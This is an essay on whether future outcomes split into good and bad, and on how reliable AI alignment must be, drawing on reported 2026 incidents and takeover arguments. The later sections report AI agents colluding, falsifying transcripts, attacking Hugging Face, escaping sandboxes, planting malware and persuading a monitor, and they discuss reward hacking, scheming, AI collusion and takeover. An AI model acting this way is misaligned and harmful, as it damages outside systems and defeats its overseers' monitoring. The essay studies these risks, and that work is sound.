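Bostrom once wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi turn this remark into a precise and much stronger thesis, which they call Dichotomy and reject. It concerns how probable each level of value is, counting only the difference that humans and their descendants make to the universe. Dichotomy is true if a graph of these probabilities has one hump near zero, another at some very high value and almost nothing in between, and if no action could move an outcome out of the two humps.

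If the possible outcomes fell into two groups, people could improve the long-term future only by making the better group more likely, which is roughly what Maxipok recommends. The two-group thesis looks false at first sight, because a permanent dictator could make the world anything from as bad as possible to as good as possible, depending on what he wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still think there are interesting arguments for it.

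One argument that outcomes fall into two groups is that good societies get better. Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would come ever closer to it. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might be bound to go on and achieve 90 per cent, much as an object passing a planet either escapes or falls in.

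The dictator is again the obvious counterexample. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it because he suspected it would change him. A free society could also get its ethics wrong, or discover the truth after earlier decisions had limited what it could do. Great wealth might help, since people who already have all they want for themselves could spend the rest on doing good, but they could just as well spend it on temples or on trying to be richer than each other. Competition might push every surviving society towards the same form, good or not, so that the survivors' outcomes formed a single group. MacAskill and Assadi expect future people to understand such pressures and to be able to coordinate against them, but Assadi's other work, on how competition could lead humans to lose control of the future, makes this look harder.

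Value might instead have an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(*w*), where *w* is its total wellbeing and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. If common-sense utopia has a *w* of 2, its value is 0.96. A future with a thousand times as much wellbeing would be worth at most 0.04 more.

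This fits a common intuition. MacAskill and Assadi say that by their own common sense, no future is so good that people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of it and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. A limit also avoids fanaticism, the willingness to sacrifice a great deal for a tiny chance of an even greater reward. But the limit must be low enough that most futures get near it, and high enough that the present world is not near it already, or there would be little to gain from a long future.

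Other civilisations raise a further problem. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, then what people ought to do today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were and on how many aliens exist. If there are many aliens, humanity can move the total only along a tiny stretch of the curve. Because the curve is smooth, that stretch is nearly straight, so doubling what humanity contributes would roughly double the value it adds, and the limit would make no difference.

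The most serious problem is suffering. Making a utopia ten times larger may not seem to make it anywhere near ten times better, but making Infernotopia ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse, and it could always be made worse still. If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, bad futures could be spread over a huge range with no reason to cluster. Humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. If common-sense utopia, which could fit into one of them, is nearly as good as a future can get, then filling all of them with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. A probability of such a hell greater than 1 in 10^22 would then make human survival bad on average.

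The remaining argument is that the best way to use matter and energy may produce vastly more value than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a limit. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that counts, valorium might be whatever kind of computer yields the most pleasure per joule. Civilisations that didn't produce valorium would be worth almost nothing compared with one that did. MacAskill and Assadi's threshold is that the average likely use, excluding harmful uses and those close to the best, would have to be less than a thousandth as efficient as the best uses.

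It isn't enough to point out that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost none of them is a working car either, yet General Motors makes cars. The comparison has to be with what people are likely to do. Here the evidence, which all comes from human experience, is thin:

- Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the happiness before his epileptic fits in similar terms. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.
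- Against this, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. This doesn't exclude enormous differences between kinds of experience, such as holding a newborn child and eating ice cream.
- Few people would exchange ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of feeling nothing either way. That suggests they don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they know.
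- But human brains may be a poor guide. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, and it can't gain nearly as much in that time, so evolution had more reason to make intense pain than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might have much higher peaks.

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people should be agnostic, which seems right. The argument is also harder to assess if something other than pleasure matters, because nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

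### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide up the universe, and only some of them may produce it. If those groups hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future achieves about 30 per cent of the possible value. Individuals could also split their own budgets between valorium and other things. The shares could be any size, and people could influence them, for example by helping groups with better values get a larger part of space when settlement begins. MacAskill and Assadi consider this a strong objection to Dichotomy. The objection is weaker if value has an upper limit, because a modest share of the resources might then be enough to get near that limit, but only if the other groups don't use theirs to do harm.

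The objection is strongest if there are few groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has an independent 30 per cent chance of using its equal share well. With four groups, the fraction of the universe put to good use has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so outcomes are widely spread. With ten thousand groups, the standard deviation is less than half a point, and almost every future in which space is divided up achieves close to 30 per cent. The distribution then has two humps again, at 0 and at 30 per cent. But this isn't enough to defend Dichotomy, because anything that raised each group's chance from 30 to 35 per cent would move the upper hump to 35 per cent. The groups are also unlikely to be independent, since they would all descend from one civilisation and might share its mistakes.

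The other general objection to Dichotomy is uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how much better the best uses of resources are. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 per cent chance of being true, and otherwise expects futures to be spread fairly evenly, still gives plenty of probability to outcomes in the middle, so they would still have reason to work on middling improvements.

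A defender of Dichotomy can answer that if the best futures are far more valuable when valorium exists, that case should dominate the decision even if it is less likely. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning also favors more extreme views. Someone who takes seriously a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest should also give some credence to views on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view always dominates, and the expected value is not finite.

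### How hard is a near-best future to reach?

Rejecting Dichotomy doesn't show that survivors will do well. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a mostly great future is a narrow target that humanity would be very unlikely to hit without aiming at it. Whether people would aim at it is a separate question.

They begin with a present-day example, the tens of billions of farm animals that humans keep in misery each year. That suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People who reject this example usually have another, such as millions of preventable child deaths, over 70 million abortions a year, or widespread loss of faith. People disagree about what the catastrophe is, but on most of these views a severe moral failure is under way and many of those taking part don't notice it.

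A future that seems utopian by common sense could still fall far short of the best possible one. The total view in population ethics adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it implies that a flourishing civilisation in one solar system is billions of times less valuable than one that fills a galaxy, even though the smaller civilisation's citizens would not notice anything missing. On a view that counts only wellbeing above some positive threshold, a vast population of happy but very short-lived beings might be worse than nothing. Treating digital minds as property could harm most of the population, but giving them all a vote could soon put them in charge of everything, which would be a disaster if human values are specially important. Beings in permanent bliss, without friends or knowledge, would be ideal if only pleasure matters, but nearly worthless if other things matter too. Often no option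 would rate highly on every reasonable moral view.

A simple model shows how such flaws might combine. Let the value of the future be the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, about 1.5 per cent reach 0.24, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but it is worth less than 0.07. The model's graph has a single hump near zero and a long, thin tail, so it supports the pessimistic half of Dichotomy but not the optimistic half. The model also assumes that the factors multiply, which is disputed. If they added up or made up for each other instead, far more futures would be middling.

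Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask more generally which moral views are "fussy", meaning that very few futures come close to the best, and which are "easygoing". If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies. To come close to the best, a society would also have to use the resources it reached in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a bolder claim here than *Beyond Existential Risk* does. They think it likely that only a small fraction of uses would be even half as efficient as the best. Falling short by a factor of two is much easier than falling short by a factor of a thousand, so the two positions are compatible.

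Whether a view that limits the value humanity can add is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. For example, one future might have 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another 5 units of good and no bad. If we subtract the bad from the good and then apply the curve, again using tanh, both futures are worth almost exactly 1. If we apply the curve to good and bad separately and then subtract, the first future is worth only 0.24, because the good is already near its limit while the single unit of bad still subtracts 0.76. With this second method, one bad star system among 10^22 excellent ones could stop a future from being mostly great.

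Subtracting bads from goods first gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find its consequences strange. A million galaxies of joy could exactly balance a million galaxies of torment, making the whole no better or worse than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make it mostly great. They conclude that easygoing views are a small and not very plausible minority. That conclusion is only as strong as their judgements about which consequences are too strange to accept. The view that value is proportional to resources also has a strange consequence, since it requires preferring a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

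Someone unsure which view is right might average the values that the views assign. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view with no limit on value and 0.8 on each of two views with an upper limit, so the average is about 0.53. This average is of limited help because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, which very probably leads to common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia (their word for a near-best future), a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is far better if the gap is equally important on every view, but the ambitious plan is better under another plausible way of matching the views' scales. People who agreed on all the probabilities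 could therefore still disagree about which risks to take.

### A weaker form of Dichotomy

A weaker and more plausible form of Dichotomy allows exceptions, such as a universe shared equally between two civilisations, only one of which uses its half well. It claims that *most* of the things people could lock in that predictably lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. A loss that large is itself an existential catastrophe, so avoiding existential catastrophes would still cover most of what matters.

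Suppose a treaty locks in common-sense utopia forever, and without it humanity would have reached the best feasible future. On the gamble measure, the treaty loses more than 90 per cent of that future's value only if people should prefer a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future, and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Hardly anyone's first reaction is to take that gamble. But if value is proportional to resources, people should take it even at far worse odds. The product model also supports the weaker thesis, because fixing a single factor at 0.1 instead of 1 removes nine-tenths of the value.

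If the weaker thesis is true, it gives the case for alignment only limited support. Existential catastrophes would then include a wrong view of digital minds, a wasteful division of space and a mistaken idea of wellbeing. Perfectly obedient AI systems could help people make any of these mistakes permanent. If more kinds of mistake are nearly as bad as extinction, misaligned AI accounts for a smaller share of the total danger.

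### How much of the difference would alignment explain?

The spread of possible outcomes depends on how valuable aligned futures are and how much they differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers achieve robust alignment with probability 0.8, and misaligned futures are worth 0. Aligned futures have an average value *m* and a standard deviation *s*, a measure of their spread. The overall variance, the average squared distance from the mean, then has two parts. The difference between aligned and misaligned futures contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × *m*², and the differences among aligned futures contribute 0.8 × *s*².

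If aligned futures are nearly always excellent, with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the two parts of the variance are 0.1296 and 0.008, so alignment explains about 94 per cent of it. If aligned futures are mostly poor, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the parts are 0.0016 and 0.032, and alignment explains about 5 per cent. The table gives two more variations.

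| Aligned futures | Average | Standard deviation | Value of misaligned futures | Variance explained by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always excellent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 94% |
| Mostly poor, some good | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5% |
| One in ten perfect, the rest worthless | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2% |
| Mostly poor, some good | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 | 86% |

In the first three rows, alignment is necessary for any value at all, but it is the largest factor only in the first. In the third row, every future is worth either 0 or 1, so the outcomes fall into two distinct groups. Alignment still explains almost none of the variation there, because another factor determines which aligned futures turn out well. A split into two groups therefore supports the claim that the future depends mainly on alignment only if alignment is what separates the groups.

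Even if alignment accounts for only a small share of the variance, working on it could still be the best use of people's time, because they might have no way to influence whatever makes one aligned future better than another. The shares also depend heavily on how bad failure would be. In the last row, aligned futures are as disappointing as in the second, but misaligned AI produces a future as bad as the best feasible future is good. Someone who expects little from success can still think that alignment matters most if they fear that failure would bring vast suffering and not just an empty universe.

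## How reliable would AI systems have to be, and how near are present ones?

The share of the future's variance that alignment explains depends partly on how likely developers are to achieve it, and so far that likelihood has been an invented number. A better estimate would have to be based on what an AI system must do to be robust and on how present systems behave.

### What robust alignment demands

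A robustly aligned hospital system has to cope with an epidemic that nobody planned for, but strong optimisation can cause trouble even in familiar situations. Developers train a system partly by scoring what it does, and a score rarely captures everything they want. A system that compares three plans will probably pick a decent one, but one that searches millions may find the rare plan that scores highest because of a mistake in the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking. A system that earns rewards this way in training may look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

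A robustly aligned system also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. This is hard to check because present systems often write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models.

AI systems need to be more reliable the more widely they are used. A human official's bad judgement mostly affects one office, but a company can run a million copies of a model, all with the same flaws. AI systems also help build their replacements, so good behaviour has to carry over to successors that nobody has tested yet.

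Still, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that an AI system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though his friend has never had one. People can also make the task easier by keeping dangerous options out of a system's reach.

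### How low the failure rate would have to be

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems make a billion decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9), or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

To keep the total risk of disaster below 1 per cent over a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay near one in a hundred million. If AI systems made a billion dangerous decisions a day, each could carry only about a 1 in 36 billion billion chance of disaster.

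No testing programme could confirm such a rate directly. If a system never fails in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 150 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 2 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, all in situations similar to those that matter.

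Meeting this demand is less hopeless than it looks, because the risk can shrink over time, as it does for a regime that secures itself in stages. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 during the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent. Safeguards can also catch errors before they do lasting damage. If one action in a thousand is harmful, and each of three independent safeguards misses 1 per cent of harmful actions, only one action in a billion is harmful and gets past all three.

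All of these calculations except the one with a falling yearly risk assume that failures are independent. This assumption makes a long series of decisions look dangerous and several layers of safeguards look strong, but neither conclusion is reliable if the failures have a common cause.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose all the billion decisions come from copies of one model, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the model has a flaw that makes every decision disastrous. The average number of disasters is one, as before, but the chance of any disaster falls from 63 per cent to one in a billion. This would be reassuring if anyone could defend such a low figure for the chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the chance is 5 per cent, the total risk is at least 5 per cent, no matter how rarely the copies make ordinary mistakes.

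In July 2026, hundreds of copies did go wrong together. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

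Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents were mainly after clues about how the test was scored. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using one, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out. Some gave up their own chance of passing in order to run risky experiments for the group. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the others. (In separate research, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.)

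About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose safeguards against hacking OpenAI had switched off for the test. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 per cent of all the agents launched took part in the attack. If agents had joined independently at that rate, about 19 of the 533 active on the message board during the attack would have taken part, but at least 480 did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most agents that found the board were already trying to cheat, but it shows how wrong predictions based on a small average rate can be when agents influence one another.

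The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

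### Safeguards that share the error

A safeguard can also fail for the same reason as the system it watches. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

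Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitors, itself built on a Claude model, would have caught this. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. Multiplying the two systems' error rates would not have accounted for this influence of one system on the other.

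The filters that Anthropic puts on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but the exercises ran without these filters, as is normal in tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's newer live monitors also reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The researchers noticed only fakes that were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

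### How often present systems misbehave

The measured rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on what people count. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. Those four cases comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. However, very few of the other runs would have combined a hacking task with an accidental connection to the internet.

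Anthropic tested its models in a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs. A related test gave models ordinary technical jobs that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed test environment.

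| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models are much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but Opus 5 did worse in the hacking exercise than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs, so a perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

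The percentages for the hacking exercise are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was right. Whether it would behave better in a real situation depends on whether it can recognise one. Mythos 5 had either failed to recognise a real situation or convinced itself that the situation was fake.

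Training can lower such rates a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models to reason about explicit rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the people in charge don't share. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

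That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but o3 still acted covertly in about one in 250 trials. A covert action in a stress test is far from a disaster, so this rate shouldn't be compared directly with one in a billion. A more serious problem is that the models also became more likely to remark that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

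AI systems can now do some of this corrective work themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had searched for training methods to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable. For deception, Claude's best method closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not optimised for and, according to Anthropic's full write-up, on a model 4.5 times larger.

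This is some of the best evidence that alignment could keep up as AI systems build their own successors. But in each case the agents had a score to improve, and they worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. There is no such score for a hidden flaw, and if the AI system doing the research has the same flaw, it may not look for it.

### Persistence and restraint

Developers want agents to keep trying when a task is hard but to stop when they lack permission. Training agents to persist can make them less likely to stop, as OpenAI seems to have found with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026.

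Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable when explaining what it had done. OpenAI shelved the release, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI plans to look for the cause and use the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

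The press accounts give no failure rates, so it's hard to say how far short the model fell. It is mildly encouraging that OpenAI's testing found the problem before release and that the company gave up a launch over it. But the trend is discouraging, since a more capable model behaved worse than the one before it.

Anthropic had faced a similar choice with Mythos 5 and decided the other way. It trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

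In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. It measured biased reasoning, which means explaining away evidence that gets in the way of a task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version the company had chosen. So at least part of the problem had a known remedy, but Anthropic left it out because it couldn't tell from its tests how much it mattered.

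### Do good results carry over?

Some people think that alignment is arriving more or less by default, because models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, customers don't want agents that lie to them, and developers fix flaws as they find them. Anthropic's measurements give this view some support. Most of its earlier models had average scores for biased reasoning between about 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic hadn't been tracking this behaviour closely during that time, so the improvement seems to have come from other changes in training.

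Its models also passed a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models attacked, but a variant that researchers had deliberately trained to hack its rewards attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that the worst behaviour may come from particular training flaws that developers can find and remove.

Carlsmith is hopeful about studying AI behaviour systematically. Psychologists' experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically limited, but researchers can put the same AI system through an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time, and use other AI systems to do much of the work. He thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more extensive behavioural testing than people do for even the most trusted positions.

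He also lists reasons this might not be enough. Evaluators can't always tell whether an answer is honest or whether a complicated action is safe. They can't show a system what the world would look like if somebody had really cured cancer. As systems become more capable, fewer tests are safe to run, because a system good enough at manipulation or hacking might do harm during the test.

Sceptics argue that tests on today's models are very weak evidence about stronger ones. When a weak model talks about seizing power, it may only be imitating stories, and its good conduct may be imitation too. A stronger system might correctly conclude that taking control would serve its aims, and training it to behave well in stories wouldn't make that conclusion false. It might also have learned from the researchers' papers exactly what they hoped to see. Good results could then come from either an aligned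 system or one waiting for a chance to take control. People also dispute whether anything learned from weaker systems would still hold once systems were capable of taking control.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this case. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 had such serious problems, because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Even good behaviour in the real world may not be typical of a model. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

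But the incidents are much better evidence of recklessness than of hidden ambition. Anthropic found that its models kept to their assigned exercises and didn't try to conceal what they had done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did conceal things and cooperate on a large scale, but as far as the investigators could tell, they were trying to pass a test. A system that wasn't trying to take control could still do irreversible harm through such recklessness if the task were important enough and the tools powerful enough. It would probably be easier to catch than one deliberately waiting for its chance.

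Anthropic's risk assessments have become more cautious even as measured behaviour has improved. In July, Anthropic repeated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 its judgement that Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, posed very low alignment risk. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, since it now had less reason to trust that good results meant good behaviour.

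## How many attempts will there be?

Developers could accept tests they don't fully trust if they could always correct an AI system after releasing it. Car makers, for example, sell a car, find out what breaks and improve the design. Yudkowsky thinks this method will eventually stop working for AI, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to correct it. If he is right, developers will by then need to know enough about alignment to avoid such a failure.

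### The first critical try

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" (quoted in Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*). He meant the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Such a system might design molecular machines and pay somebody to mix the ingredients, or break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a lot from weaker systems because they survive their mistakes with them. Yudkowsky thought that if people could also retry after fatal mistakes, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

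More generally, the first critical try is the point at which AI systems become able to take over, so people's safety starts to depend on whether the systems try to.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call these two periods Before and After. Developers have to align their systems Before, but they find out whether it worked only After. An AI system's incentives change at the boundary, as well as its abilities. A system that predicts it would lose a fight has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, and that reason disappears once it predicts it would win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. The townspeople could still throw him out, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

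Researchers could try to test an AI by tricking it into believing that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the test works only if the trick puts the AI in the same state of mind as a real chance would. To know whether it does, researchers would need a good theory of how the AI thinks, and they couldn't check that theory against the real case without risking a takeover.

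### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky came back to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). He thinks critics keep mistaking "only one try" for a claim that nobody can learn anything beforehand. His historical examples are people who had learned a great deal and failed anyway.

NASA's engineers couldn't repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, six years after the landing, they sent an update to stop its ageing battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have fixed the mistake. Yudkowsky compares a repair channel like this to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without abolishing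 gravity. Retraining and shutdown are the repair channels for AI, and a misaligned system might break them on purpose.

The Mars Observer probe, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in space.

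France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, and its forts would easily have held in the First World War. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they thought an invading army would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week. That would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it quickly enough to defeat the French.

Yudkowsky imagines a French official who objects in 1929 that war gives a country many tries. France doesn't fall when one soldier does, and invaders cross the border one battalion after another, so there will be time to learn. He calls this the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Battles repeat, but France could lose the war only once. In the same way, developers might survive and fix thousands of small failures, and the whole effort to build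 superintelligence safely would still be a single attempt. (He calls people who reason like his official "disaster monkeys", which may not help him persuade them.)

The examples show that a project can be unrepeatable even if it unfolds smoothly and most of its parts are repeatable. They are much weaker evidence of how likely failure is, since Yudkowsky chose them because they ended badly. Viking 1 is as good an example for his opponents, because it landed safely and worked for six years before the faulty update. Undefeated allies liberated France four years after it fell. There would be no such allies after a successful AI takeover, so in that respect the comparison with France understates the danger.

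Yudkowsky has a separate argument for expecting failure. Engineers succeed at unrepeatable projects partly because they refuse hopeless ones. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that stops people ageing would say no, because nobody knows what a working version would look like. Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence is more like designing that virus than building a space probe, since people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

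### What "only one try" leaves open

Carlsmith points out that anybody who drinks from a bottle of water makes a critical try. If the water were poisoned, they would not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. The same is true of an experiment near a supervolcano that has a negligible chance of setting it off. Every existential risk allows only one failure, by definition, so the phrase "critical try" is alarming only if there is some other reason to think failure is reasonably likely.

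Carlsmith also distinguishes being unsure whether something is safe from needing great skill to make it safe. Suppose a company can't tell whether its new system is scheming. Ordinary training may not produce schemers. If so, a careless company would be as likely to survive as a careful one, but releasing the system would still have been reckless given what the company knew.

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They practise in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they need. Carlsmith suspects that the real worry about critical tries is that AI won't allow this kind of practice. That may be so, but it doesn't follow from the last step being irreversible.

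### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

There might never be a critical try if AI systems never get into a position to take over. Carlsmith says an AI system, or a set of them, has a decisive strategic advantage when it would succeed in taking over if it tried. He distinguishes four kinds by how many AI agents would have to act and whether they would have to act together.

An agent has a **unilateral** advantage if it could take over without help from any other. Everyone's safety then depends on what that agent chooses to do. Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let this happen, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. Power, including the power of AI systems, would have to stay widely spread, and defences would have to keep improving. This would be hard if one system could copy or improve itself very quickly. He counts copies as one agent if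 they pursue the same goals for the world, and includes any successors they train to share those goals. A company that runs a million copies of one model might therefore be closer to creating a unilateral advantage than it thinks.

**Coordination.** No agent could take over alone, but some group of them could together, and they are able to coordinate. Defending against a takeover by a single agent can create this situation, because people might need one superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker and another to supervise an assistant whose work people can't follow. If these AIs joined forces with the ones they guard against, they might be stronger than everybody else. The critical try comes when people depend on the AIs choosing not to join forces.

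People could delay that point by relying less on AI agents for defence and more on tools whose properties they can verify, AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own, and human work. They could also deny the agents any private means of communication. This is harder than it sounds even with present systems, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised a message board. Carlsmith thinks it could be an important defence against AI that is only somewhat superhuman, but doubts that it would hold against much more capable systems. Yudkowsky has no faith in setting superintelligences to watch one another. He expects that they would make a deal with one another, and that none would insist on sparing the Earth if nobody knew how to align any of them.

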